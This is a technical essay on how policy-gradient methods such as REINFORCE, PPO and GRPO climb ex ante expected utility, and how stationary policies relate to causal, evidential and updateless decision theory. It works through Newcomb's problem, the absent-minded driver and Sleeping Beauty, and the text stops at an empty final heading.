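# Gradient training of policies, ex ante expected utility and decision theory

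## Expected utility as a function of the policy, and the decision theories at issue

A policy assigns a probability to each available action for every observation an agent might receive. A chess program has a policy, and so does a language model that picks its next word. Engineers commonly produce policies by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change to a policy's adjustable numbers that would most improve a score. When the score is how well the policy does on average, judged before the agent has observed anything, gradient descent raises the policy's ex ante ("beforehand") expected utility.

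Decision theory is the study of rational choice. Its main schools disagree about cases where someone can predict what the agent will do or where the agent forgets, so we can ask which school's advice a policy trained in this way ends up following. Answering that requires some definitions, mostly from game theory.

Game theorists draw a decision problem as a tree. Each path from the root to a leaf is a complete history h of what happens, and its utility u(h) is a number for how good that outcome is for the agent. Each point before a leaf is a move by either the agent or "chance", which stands for everything outside the agent. Decision points that the agent cannot tell apart form an information set, and the policy has to treat them alike because the agent observes the same thing at each.

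To get the probability of a history under a policy π, multiply together the probabilities of its steps. An agent's step contributes π(a | I), the probability of action a at information set I; a chance step contributes a constant. The ex ante expected utility of the policy is then a sum over complete histories:

U(π) = Σ_h u(h) · P(h | π)

In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) write the sum in full and note that U is a polynomial in the probabilities that make up the policy. Its degree is at most the largest number of decisions the agent can face on the way to a leaf. A policy is ex ante optimal if no other policy has a higher U.

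Machine-learning practitioners typically minimise a loss, so we define the loss as minus U. Descending the loss then means increasing U, and a local minimum of the loss is a local maximum of U. "Descent" will always refer to the loss and "maximum" to U.

### Choosing a policy and choosing an act

U ranks whole policies from a standpoint before the first observation. In most everyday choices, by contrast, the agent has already observed something and picks a single act with more information than it had at the start.

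Causal and evidential decision theory, the two best-known theories of choice, both take this later standpoint. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write them in a form that makes the comparison easy. Let s be a hidden state of the world and e the outcome.

- Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the act a with the highest Σ_s P(s) Σ_e P(e | s, a) u(e).
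- Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the act a with the highest Σ_s P(s | a) Σ_e P(e | s, a) u(e).

The formulas differ only in the probability of the hidden state s. An EDT agent treats its own act a as evidence about s, so it uses P(s | a). A CDT agent uses P(s), because it holds that an act should not change its belief about anything the act does not cause. Both probabilities already take the agent's observations into account.

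An updateless agent instead finds the policy π* that maximises U(π). On observing o, it acts as π*(· | o) prescribes, even if it would prefer another act given o.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case for telling these theories apart is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

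A CDT agent takes both boxes because the money is already there or it isn't, and the second box adds $1,000 either way. An EDT agent takes only one, since one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is in place. An updateless agent also takes only one, because a reliable predictor fills the box only if the agent's policy is to one-box.

Philosophers have not settled the matter. Everitt et al. cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* describes how causal decision theorists can explain why one-boxers end up richer. On this account, a rational person who expected to face the problem would cultivate a disposition to one-box, but the act of one-boxing would still be irrational when the time came. The account therefore accepts that one-boxing is the better policy as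 measured by U.

EDT and updateless choice give the same answer here, but they differ when the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. In Everitt and colleagues' analysis, an EDT agent refuses to look, because once it knew the contents, its act would no longer be evidence about them and it would take both boxes. They consider the winning strategy to be indifferent about looking and to one-box regardless. An updateless agent can follow that strategy, since the predictor rewards a policy of one-boxing whatever the agent sees.

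Treating acts as evidence can also lead to bad choices. In the same paper's toxoplasmosis problem, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but people with the parasite are more likely to do it, so an EDT agent abstains to avoid evidence that it is infected. A CDT agent pets the kitten. The paper argues that CDT is right in this case but wrong in Newcomb's problem, and concludes that neither theory is the final answer.

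### Where the theories agree, and two ways they come apart

In most problems that engineers train policies on, none of this matters. Suppose that the agent remembers everything it has seen and done (game theorists call this perfect recall), and that the policy affects the world only through the actions it produces. Pick an information set I that the agent reaches with positive probability, and hold the rest of the policy fixed. Some histories pass through I and some do not, so

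U(π) = (terms without π(· | I)) + P(reach I) · Σ_a π(a | I) · E[u | I, a]

With perfect recall the agent visits I at most once in any history, and only chance and the agent's choices at earlier information sets affect the probability of getting there. So P(reach I) is a constant as far as π(· | I) is concerned. The agent's belief about which point of I it has reached is constant too, because its own earlier acts are the same on the way to every one of those points and their probabilities cancel. Whatever maximises the last sum therefore maximises U as well, and it makes no difference whether the agent decides beforehand or waits until it gets to I. That brings EDT into line with updateless choice. CDT joins them because the act carries no news about the hidden state beyond what the agent already knows, so P(s | a) = P(s) and the two formulas become one. (At an information set that the policy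 never reaches, U is silent, and an ex ante optimal policy may prescribe anything there.)

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the same argument informally in a comment on a post by IAFF-User-111 (2015), *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning* (UDT is updateless decision theory). He wrote that if the policy matters only through the agent's actions, conditioning on an act is the same as intervening to bring it about, and behaviour after an observation affects only what follows that observation. IAFF-User-111 replied that a model of how trajectories depend on the policy might contain non-causal correlations, and Christiano agreed that the theories would diverge in that case. Christiano had already named forgetting as another exception.

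The argument fails if the agent forgets, because P(reach I), or the agent's belief about where in I it is, then depends on the agent's own policy. The usual example is from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver must leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The driver cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has passed one. If he has to choose one action for both, his best plan is to keep driving, which is worth 1. But at an intersection, thinking it equally likely to be the first or the second, he calculates that leaving is worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2. He now wants to abandon his plan, even though his preferences are the same and he has learned nothing he did not expect to learn.

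If the driver may randomise, and continues with probability p at each exit, then U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p². This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The squared term comes from absentmindedness, the kind of forgetting in which the agent may face one decision twice without knowing it. The driver gains by randomising, which an agent with perfect recall never does.

Even machines with good memories can be in the driver's position. Tewolde and colleagues mention a program that runs on many phones at once, where no copy can access what the others have seen, and an agent that people run in simulation before they let it act in the real world. If one policy governs all the copies, the problem has the structure of imperfect recall.

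The other departure is to let the environment depend on the policy. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, normally assumes that the environment stays the same whatever the agent's policy, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) points out. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption and lets rewards and transitions depend directly on the policy. Some of the chance steps in the sum for U then have probabilities that vary with π instead of staying constant. Newcomb's problem has this form, since the probability that the opaque box is full depends on how the agent is disposed to choose. U is still well defined, but the policy now affects it in a way that does not depend on the agent's own act.

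### Maxima and stationary policies

Christiano also said in his comment that he thought direct policy search was the only method people used for agents that forget, and that it amounts to updateless choice if the episodes (complete runs of the task) are independent. This equivalence holds for a search that finds the best policy. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find it, as a single curve can show.

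The curve comes from Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* Two twins, Dorothea and Theodora, have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora faces the decision twice, with a drug wiping her memory in between, and Dorothea benefits only if Theodora keeps silent both times. Dorothea keeps silent with probability p. Because the twins reason so similarly, she thinks that Theodora will keep silent on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Her expected utility comes to

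U(p) = 2(1 − p) + 3(1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³)²

At p = 0 this is about 2.08. It falls to about 1.68 near p = 0.36, rises to about 2.19 near p = 0.88, and drops back to 2.08 at p = 1.

A global maximum is a policy such that no other policy has a higher U, which here is p ≈ 0.88. A local maximum is a policy such that no nearby policy has a higher U. Both p ≈ 0.88 and p = 0 are local maxima, the latter because p cannot be negative and a small increase in p lowers U. Being stationary is a weaker condition, which requires only that no small permitted change raises U to first order. For a single variable, this means that U does not slope upwards in any direction the policy can move. (In optimisation theory, such a policy is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point.) Both local maxima are stationary. So is p ≈ 0.36, where the slope is zero, although it is the worst policy on the curve. The point p = 1 is not stationary,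 because a small decrease in p raises U.

Gradient descent with small steps ends at p = 0 if it starts below 0.36 and at p ≈ 0.88 if it starts above. Every step raises ex ante expected utility in both cases, but only one of the two endpoints is the policy an updateless agent would follow.

An efficient method exists for finding the global maximum of U when the agent has perfect recall, but searching for it directly is often impractical when the agent forgets. Tewolde and colleagues prove that for agents that forget, just deciding whether some policy reaches a given value of U is NP-hard (no known method solves all such problems in reasonable time), even for a tree three moves deep with a single information set. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested algorithms on 61 problems of this kind, and a leading commercial solver that guarantees global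 optima converged only on tiny ones. They looked instead for stationary policies, which gradient methods can find at much larger scale.

### Two readings of "ex ante optimal"

Which policy is best ex ante can depend on how far in advance it is evaluated. Cooper and colleagues imagine a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. Suppose an adult agent asks which policy it would be best to commit to. Committing to one-box cannot affect a forecast the predictor made decades ago, so on a causal reading of "best" the ex ante optimal policy is to two-box. On an evidential reading it is to one-box, since being committed to one-boxing is evidence of having the genes that lead the predictor to fill the box. If one instead imagines choosing the agent's genes before its birth, the causal reading also favours one-boxing.

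The same dependence on timing appears when Everitt and colleagues offer the agent a contract before it faces the boxes. The contract costs $300,000 and binds the agent to pay another $2,000 if it two-boxes, which makes two-boxing worse than one-boxing. A CDT agent buys the contract if the predictor has not yet made its prediction and declines if it has. An EDT agent never buys it, because it expects to one-box anyway.

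*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* gives another case, which uses the counterfactual mugging. In this problem, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent a large sum, provided it had predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Suppose the agent made itself updateless only after the predictor had made its prediction. If it did so for causal reasons, it refuses to pay, because becoming updateless cannot have influenced the prediction. If it did so for evidential reasons, it can still have reason to pay.

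Cooper and her co-authors define ex ante expected utility evidentially, by conditioning on the policy, and U has that meaning from here on. It equals the causal version whenever the standpoint is early enough that everything that depends on the policy is causally downstream of it.

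## How policy gradient methods climb ex ante expected utility

A neural network's weights, written here as a vector θ, determine its policy. Policy gradient methods estimate the gradient of U with respect to θ, then move θ a small step along it. Calculating the gradient exactly would require summing over every possible history, and engineers seldom know each history's probability. But they can get an estimate that is right on average by running the policy and recording what happens.

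### Deriving the gradient

Let a_t be the agent's t-th action in a history h, I_t the information set where it takes that action, and C(h) the product of the chance steps. Then

P(h | θ) = C(h) · Π_t π_θ(a_t | I_t)

Since U is the sum of u(h) · P(h | θ) over histories, its gradient is

∇U(θ) = Σ_h u(h) · ∇P(h | θ)

Sampling cannot estimate this sum as it stands, because its terms are not weighted by the probabilities of the histories. An identity from calculus, ∇P = P · ∇ log P, puts the weights back:

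∇U(θ) = Σ_h P(h | θ) · u(h) · ∇ log P(h | θ)

The logarithm turns the product of steps into a sum, log C(h) + Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | I_t). If C(h) does not depend on θ, its gradient is zero, which leaves

∇U(θ) = E[ u(h) · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | I_t) ]

This is called the score-function gradient because statisticians call the gradient of a log-probability the score. The right-hand side is an average over histories that the policy itself generates, so one run of the policy gives an unbiased estimate of ∇U. The estimates from many runs average out to the true gradient, and computing them doesn't require knowing the chance probabilities.

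The derivation assumes that the environment's probabilities do not depend on θ. Machine-learning papers often build this assumption into their notation. *Dropout Strategy in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, writes the probability of a history as a product in which only the policy has the subscript θ. Nota and Thomas (2019) state the assumption explicitly in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* If a predictor's forecast depends on θ, then C(h) does too, and the formula omits part of the gradient.

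The agent's memory, on the other hand, does not matter. In the highway problem, a driver who continues with probability p at each exit has U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p², and the slope of this is 4 − 6p. The score-function formula gives the same answer:

- Leaving at the first exit earns 0, so it contributes nothing.
- Continuing and then leaving has probability p(1 − p), utility 4 and score 1/p − 1/(1 − p). It contributes 4(1 − p) − 4p.
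- Continuing twice has probability p², utility 1 and score 2/p, because the driver used the same probability twice. It contributes 2p.

The contributions add up to 4 − 6p, which is zero at the driver's best policy, p = 2/3.

### One REINFORCE update

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of estimate into a family of algorithms that he called REINFORCE. In its plainest form, one update goes as follows:

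1. Run the policy for one episode with the current θ, and record every observation and action.
2. Add up the rewards to get the utility u of the episode.
3. For each action the agent took, compute ∇ log π_θ(a_t | I_t), and add these scores together.
4. Multiply the sum by u and by a small step size α, and add the result to θ.
5. Discard the episode and start again with the new θ.

Each score points in the direction that makes the agent more likely to repeat the action. A high u thus reinforces everything the agent did in the episode, including any mistakes. These errors in credit cancel out over many episodes, but Williams found the method very slow because it spreads credit or blame evenly over all the earlier steps.

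In his proof for episodes with many steps, he imagines a separate copy of the network at each time step. All the copies have the same weights, so the gradient for the real network is the sum of the gradients for the copies. The proof relies on the same assumption about the environment, that the weights affect the reward only through the network's outputs.

The simplest example has a single decision, where action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0. One weight w sets the probability of A through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Then U = p, and the score is 1 − p after A and −p after B. If p = 0.1, the agent takes A one time in ten, and w rises by 0.9α. The rest of the time it takes B, the reward is 0 and w stays the same. The average step is therefore 0.09α, where 0.09 is p(1 − p), the slope of U with respect to w.

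### Baselines

The steps in this example average 0.09α, but no single step is close to that size. A baseline b reduces this noise. The update multiplies the score by u − b instead of u, where b does not depend on the action the agent is about to take. This leaves the average step unchanged because the score averages to zero: Σ_a π(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σ_a ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ_a π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

With p = 0.1, and with steps in units of α, different baselines give:

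| Baseline b | Step after A | Step after B | Average step | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.073 |
| 0.1 (the mean reward) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.058 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.000 |

The mean reward is the usual baseline. Williams mentions that the baseline that minimizes variance generally differs from the mean and is harder to estimate, and that Peter Dayan's simulations showed only a slight gain in speed from using it.

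The baseline may also vary with what the agent observes. For a language model, an engineer can sample n answers to one prompt and subtract their mean reward from each answer's reward. If that mean includes the answer's own reward, the average update shrinks to 1 − 1/n of its size but keeps its direction.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training language models, also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This changes the objective that training climbs. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and p is the probability of a right answer to some prompt. For large groups, the average update for that prompt is ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. A prompt that the model gets right 1% of the time therefore receives about five times the weight of one that it gets right half the time. If the network can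 only get better at some prompts by getting worse at others, the resulting policy may not have the highest average success rate.

### Critics and clipping

A single episode's return is a noisy measure of how good an action was, so engineers often train a second network, a critic, to estimate it. The theory comes from Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. For an agent that observes the state s of its environment, they prove that

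∇U = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a | s) · Q(s, a)

Here d(s) is the expected frequency with which the agent visits s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking a in s. Changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, but the formula has no term for the change in d because Q(s, a) already includes the value of the states that a leads to.

A critic used only as a baseline introduces no bias, however inaccurate it is, but bias can enter when the critic's estimate replaces the actual return. Sutton and colleagues give two conditions under which the policy gradient still stays exact. The critic must have finished fitting the returns of the current policy, and the critic's gradient with respect to its own parameters must equal the policy's score. For a policy that applies a softmax (the generalisation of the logistic function to many actions) to a weighted sum of features, the critic must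 be a weighted sum of the same features, shifted to average zero in each state. A separately designed neural network generally doesn't meet the second condition, so most updates that rely on one are somewhat biased.

REINFORCE also throws away each episode after a single step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, collects a batch of episodes and takes several steps on it. For each recorded action, let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data, and let A be the estimated advantage, meaning how much better the action was than the policy's average at that observation. The action contributes

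min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a good action that had probability 0.1 stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 0.12. A bad action stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.08.

On the first step ρ is 1 for every action, no clipping occurs, and the update is the ordinary score-function estimate with A in place of u. Later steps give biased estimates of ∇U, because clipped actions contribute no gradient and because ρ corrects for the change in the action's probability but not for the change in the probability of reaching that decision. As Nota and Thomas point out, the steps within one batch can still follow the gradient of a function that treats the data and value estimates as fixed. That function differs from U and changes with every new batch.

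### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Williams had no general proof that REINFORCE converges. In a simple related algorithm, the policy is certain to settle on a single action, and there is always some chance that it settles on the worse one, even though the average update favours the better one. Suppose action A gives a reward of 2 and action B gives a reward of 1, with no baseline. Every update then makes the action the agent just took more likely, so an unlucky run of Bs can make A so improbable that the agent hardly ever tries it again. A baseline between 1 and 2 removes the problem in this case, because the update after either action then makes A more likely.

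Later theorems let the step size shrink. Sutton and colleagues assume step sizes α_k that tend to zero but have an infinite sum, bounded rewards, and bounded second derivatives of the policy. If the critic meets their conditions and there is no sampling noise, the gradient tends to zero. They call this convergence to a "locally optimal policy", but the gradient is also zero at saddle points and local minima of U, so the theorem does not establish local optimality.

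With noisy estimates, the squares of the steps must also have a finite sum. Steps of 1/k satisfy both this condition and the requirement that the steps themselves have an infinite sum. The infinite sum lets the weights travel as far as necessary, and the finite sum of squares limits the accumulated noise. Nota and Thomas note that, under suitable smoothness and noise conditions, the gradient tends to zero with probability 1 and any finite point where the weights accumulate is stationary.

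The word "finite" matters. In the example where A yields 1 and B yields 0, the gradient with respect to w is p(1 − p), which tends to zero as p approaches either 0 or 1. Always choosing B is not a stationary policy, because any increase in p raises U. It looks stationary only in terms of w, which would have to go to minus infinity for p to reach 0.

Adjusting the probabilities directly avoids this gap. Projected gradient descent takes a step and then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. Tewolde and colleagues note that, for forgetful agents, this method finds a policy within ε of stationary in time polynomial in 1/ε. In their experiments, regret matching, a family of algorithms from game solving, was often orders of magnitude faster than projected gradient descent and reached values of U at least as high.

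#### Saddle points

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons in each of two rooms and gets 1 if the choices match. By the second room it has forgotten what it did in the first. If it presses the left button with probability p in the first room and q in the second, then

U(p, q) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

At p = q = ½ the gradient is zero and U is ½, although pressing left both times would earn 1. This is a strict saddle point, since U curves upwards in at least one direction. U increases if p and q rise together and decreases if one rises while the other falls.

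Exact gradient descent on the loss can converge to this point, but only from starting points where p + q is exactly 1. Otherwise the distance of p + q from 1 grows by a factor of 1 + 2α at every step. With α = 0.01, a displacement of one millionth grows to a tenth in about 580 steps. Noise in the estimates causes such a displacement. If the noise has some component along every upward-curving direction, standard results on noisy gradient methods show that the policy has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle. The same instability drives the policy away from the worst point on the twins' curve, near p = 0.36.

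None of this helps a policy leave a suboptimal local maximum. The score-function estimate also gets less noisy as the policy becomes more deterministic, because the agent tries other actions less often. Williams conjectured that REINFORCE algorithms usually reach a local maximum but can get stuck at deterministic policies that are not local maxima.

### Softmax plateaus

A policy can also stay for a long time near a point that is not stationary. In the problem with payoffs 1 and 0, a policy that follows the exact gradient p(1 − p) with a step size of 0.1 needs about 1,080 steps to get from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5, and about 10,100 to get there from p = 0.001. Most of those steps go into the first small improvements, because the slope is close to zero when p is.

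Progress is also slow near the optimum. After k steps the remaining gap is roughly 1/(αk), so moving p from 0.5 to 0.99 takes about 1,000 more steps. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive exact constants for such rates in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*. Their formula gives half this gap when each action has its own weight, because the difference between the two weights then changes twice as fast.

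These plateaus come from the logistic function. U has a constant slope of 1 in p, so projected gradient ascent on p with the same step size would go from p = 0.001 to p = 1 in ten steps.

Long tasks produce flat regions of another kind. Suppose the agent earns 1 only if it makes the right choice 20 times in a row, and it currently gets each choice right half the time. The slope of U with respect to each weight is then 2^(−21), or about one in two million. Only about one episode in a million earns anything, and without a baseline the others produce no update. In slides for a talk on policy gradient methods, Kakade says that many real reinforcement learning problems have very flat regions, with gradients that can be exponentially small in the length of the task. An engineer who stops training when U no longer seems to improve may therefore have a policy to which none of the convergence theorems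 applies.

### The missing discount factor

So far U has been the expected total reward. Many engineers instead use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps into the episode counts γ^t as much as an immediate one. The gradient of this discounted utility is

E[ Σ_t γ^t · ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · Q_γ(s_t, a_t) ]

where Q_γ discounts later rewards relative to the time of the action. Common implementations keep the discounting inside Q_γ but leave out the factor γ^t in front. With γ = 0.99, that factor would reduce the weight of a decision at step 500 to less than 1%, so keeping it means learning very little from the later parts of an episode.

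Nota and Thomas asked whether the shortened update is the gradient of some other function, and proved that it need not be. Their example has two decisions. In the first state the agent can end the episode or go on to the second state, where one of the actions pays 1. Let x be the probability of going on and y the probability of then choosing the paying action, each set by its own weight through the logistic function. The discounted utility is γxy. The correct gradient has a factor of γ in both components, but the shortened update has it only in the first:

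- first weight: γ · x(1 − x) · y
- second weight: x · y(1 − y)

If these were the slopes of a single function, the derivative of the first with respect to the second weight would equal the derivative of the second with respect to the first. These two derivatives differ by a factor of γ, so in this problem the update does not follow the gradient of any quantity, discounted or undiscounted.

They also show that the update can lead to the worst possible policy. In their example, γ is 0 and a single weight sets the probability p of choosing action A in every state. At the first decision, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives −1. At the second, A gives −2 and leads to a later reward of 100, while B gives 2 and leads to −100. Always choosing A is better with or without discounting. The correct discounted gradient includes only the first decision and equals 2p(1 − p), which raises p. The shortened update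 also includes the second decision but leaves out the reward that follows it, which adds −4p(1 − p). The sum is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so the policy approaches always choosing B.

The authors surveyed eight algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO, and found that all eight leave out the factor. Only one of the eight original papers pointed this out. The authors clarified in an October 2026 revision that their theorem covers the plain update, summed over an episode run with the current policy. It does not directly cover complete algorithms that reuse old data, rescale the gradient or, like PPO, optimise a function defined on a fixed batch.

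Two later papers make the omission look less serious. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) treats the shortened update as an approximation to the gradient of undiscounted utility and shows that the error is at most proportional to 1 − γ. If γ rises towards 1 quickly enough relative to the shrinking step size, the usual guarantee holds again. The theorem establishes only that the limit points are stationary, although the paper's conclusion describes convergence to "the optimal policy".

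Wang and colleagues prove that if every state has separate parameters, the shortened update still reaches the global optimum of discounted utility. Leaving out the factor then changes only how fast the policy improves in each state, and can speed up convergence. When states share parameters, as in a neural network, different states can push the same weight in opposite directions, and the missing factor affects which way the weight moves. For this case, they show under a smoothness assumption that the updates repeatedly come close to a point where the true gradient is zero, with an error that shrinks as γ approaches 1.

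An agent that cannot tell two states apart has to use the same policy in both, so the result for separate parameters does not extend to forgetful agents like the driver. For them it is safer to keep the factor or to set γ = 1, which makes the factor equal to 1. Setting γ = 1 is possible whenever episodes are sure to end, as when a language model writes answers of limited length.

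## Why causal decision theory endorses stationary policies

The score-function formula gives a way to estimate the gradient of U, but it doesn't show what a zero gradient implies about the agent's choices. For that, we need the derivative of U with respect to π(a | I), the probability of taking action a at information set I. This derivative is proportional to the expected utility that a CDT agent would calculate for a on arriving at I, provided that the agent holds a particular kind of belief about where it is. When no small change to the policy can raise U to first order, such an agent has no reason to depart from the policy either.

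### The derivative of U at one information set

Let d be a decision point in I, and let P(d | π) be the probability that the agent reaches it. Let V(d, a) be the expected utility of taking action a at d and following π everywhere else. Then

∂U/∂π(a | I) = Σ_{d in I} P(d | π) · V(d, a)

The proof uses only the product rule. The probability of a history h is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and π(a | I) appears in it once for every time the agent takes a at I. To differentiate the product with respect to π(a | I), we remove these factors one at a time and add up the results. If the removed factor belongs to the decision point d, the factors before it multiply to P(d | π), and the factors after it multiply to the probability of the rest of the history, given that the agent took a at d. Multiplying by u(h) and summing over all histories in which the agent takes a at d gives P(d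 | π) · V(d, a). Summing over the decision points in I gives the identity.

Tewolde and colleagues (2023) prove this slightly differently. They add a small amount ε to π(a | I) and expand U in powers of ε. The terms in ε come from changing what the agent does at one decision point, and the terms in ε² come from changing it at two points in the same history. As ε shrinks, the ε² terms become negligible relative to the ε terms. So although a change to π(· | I) alters the agent's behaviour at every point of I, its first-order effect is the sum of the effects of altering one decision at a time.

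Raising π(a | I) on its own would make the probabilities at I add up to more than 1, so a permitted change has to take the probability from some other action b. Its effect on U is the derivative for a minus the derivative for b.

If the whole tree fits in a computer's memory, the identity also gives a fast way to calculate the exact gradient. In their 2026 experiments, Tewolde and colleagues calculate every P(d | π) in one pass down the tree and every V(d, a) in one pass back up. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

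### Beliefs about where one is

The weights P(d | π) are not yet beliefs, because they need not add up to 1. Their sum, F(I), is the number of times the agent can expect to visit I in one episode, and it can exceed 1 if the agent is absentminded. Dividing each weight by F(I) turns the weights into a probability distribution over the points of I. This way of forming a self-locating belief is called generalised thirding. Let W(a | I) be the expected utility of a under that belief:

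W(a | I) = Σ_{d in I} [P(d | π) / F(I)] · V(d, a)

The identity then becomes ∂U/∂π(a | I) = F(I) · W(a | I).

A CDT agent maximises W. The hidden state s in the CDT formula is now the agent's own position, and the agent's belief about it is the same whichever act it considers. In V(d, a), the act also has no effect on what the agent does at its other visits to I, since acting differently at one visit does not cause the agent to act differently at another. F(I) is the same for every action at I, so the derivatives rank the actions in the same order as W.

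The name "thirding" comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga popularized in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. When Beauty wakes up, what probability should she assign to heads?

Halvers answer 1/2, since the coin is fair and she knew all along that she would wake up. Thirders answer 1/3, since if the researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times, only about 500 of about 1,500 wakings would follow heads. Generalised thirding also gives 1/3. The heads waking and the two tails wakings each have a reach probability of 1/2, and these sum to F = 3/2, so each waking gets a belief of 1/3. The self-indication assumption (SIA), a rule from anthropic reasoning, gives the same beliefs because it favours possibilities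 in proportion to how many observers in one's situation they contain.

Piccione and Rubinstein define these beliefs by the same long-run frequencies. They also consider a halving rule, which splits the probability of each complete history evenly among the visits it contains. This gives Beauty a probability of 1/2 for the heads waking and 1/4 for each tails waking.

Their betting example, restated for Beauty, shows how halving can go wrong. At every waking, she is offered a bet that pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs $1 if it landed tails. A CDT agent with halving beliefs values the bet at ½ · 1.10 − ½ · 1 = +$0.05 and accepts every time. But after tails she loses twice, so her policy is worth ½ · 1.10 − ½ · 2 = −$0.45. A CDT agent with thirding beliefs values the bet at ⅓ · 1.10 − ⅔ · 1 = −$0.30 and declines. Multiplying −$0.30 by F = 3/2 gives −$0.45, which is the slope of U in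 the probability of accepting.

Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view on which rule is right, and the bet alone does not refute halving. An EDT agent with halving beliefs would also decline the bet, because it treats accepting now as a sign that it accepts at every waking and so already counts the double loss. In *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010), the philosopher Rachael Briggs argued for pairing CDT with thirding and EDT with halving. The gradient of U matches CDT only if the CDT agent has thirder beliefs.

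### The driver's gradient as a causal calculation

For the absent-minded driver, who continues with probability p at each exit, U(p) = 4p − 3p² has slope 4 − 6p and peaks at p = 2/3. The slope can be rebuilt from what he would gain by continuing at each exit instead of leaving:

- At the first exit, leaving yields 0. Continuing takes him to the second exit, where his policy yields 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. He gains 4 − 3p.
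- At the second exit, leaving yields 4 and continuing yields 1. He gains 1 − 4 = −3.

He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability p, so the weighted sum is (4 − 3p) + p(1 − 4) = 4 − 6p.

The table shows gradient descent from p = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1. Each row gives the probability the driver assigns to being at the first exit, 1/(1 + p), and how he would value the two acts as a CDT agent.

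| p | Belief in first exit | Value of leaving | Value of continuing | Slope of U | U(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 1.2500 |
| 0.600 | 0.625 | 1.500 | 1.750 | 0.400 | 1.3200 |
| 0.640 | 0.610 | 1.561 | 1.659 | 0.160 | 1.3312 |
| 0.656 | 0.604 | 1.585 | 1.623 | 0.064 | 1.3330 |
| 0.667 (limit) | 0.600 | 1.600 | 1.600 | 0.000 | 1.3333 |

The update raises p as long as continuing looks better than leaving. A higher p makes the driver more likely to be past the first exit, which favours leaving. The distance between p and 2/3 shrinks by 60% at every step. In the limit, the driver is indifferent between the two acts, so he has no objection to randomising between them as his policy prescribes.

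Both acts are worth 1.6 at the limit, but the policy is worth only 4/3 ex ante, because histories in which the driver visits two exits count twice in his beliefs and have a higher average payoff. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to a set of papers about the driver, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) report a puzzle that Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern raised about this gap. Before setting out, the driver would be indifferent between taking the trip and receiving 4/3 to give it up. At an exit he would refuse the same offer, even though he knew in advance that he would reach one.

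The identity explains why the driver refuses the offer. Suppose the offer stands at both exits, and he accepts it with a small probability q at each. Then U changes with q at a rate of F · (4/3 − 1.6) = 5/3 · (−4/15) = −4/9. Accepting occasionally makes the policy worse because some acceptances happen at the second exit, where his prospects are worth 2. If he always accepts, U is exactly 4/3 again.

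### Re-choosing the whole policy at an exit

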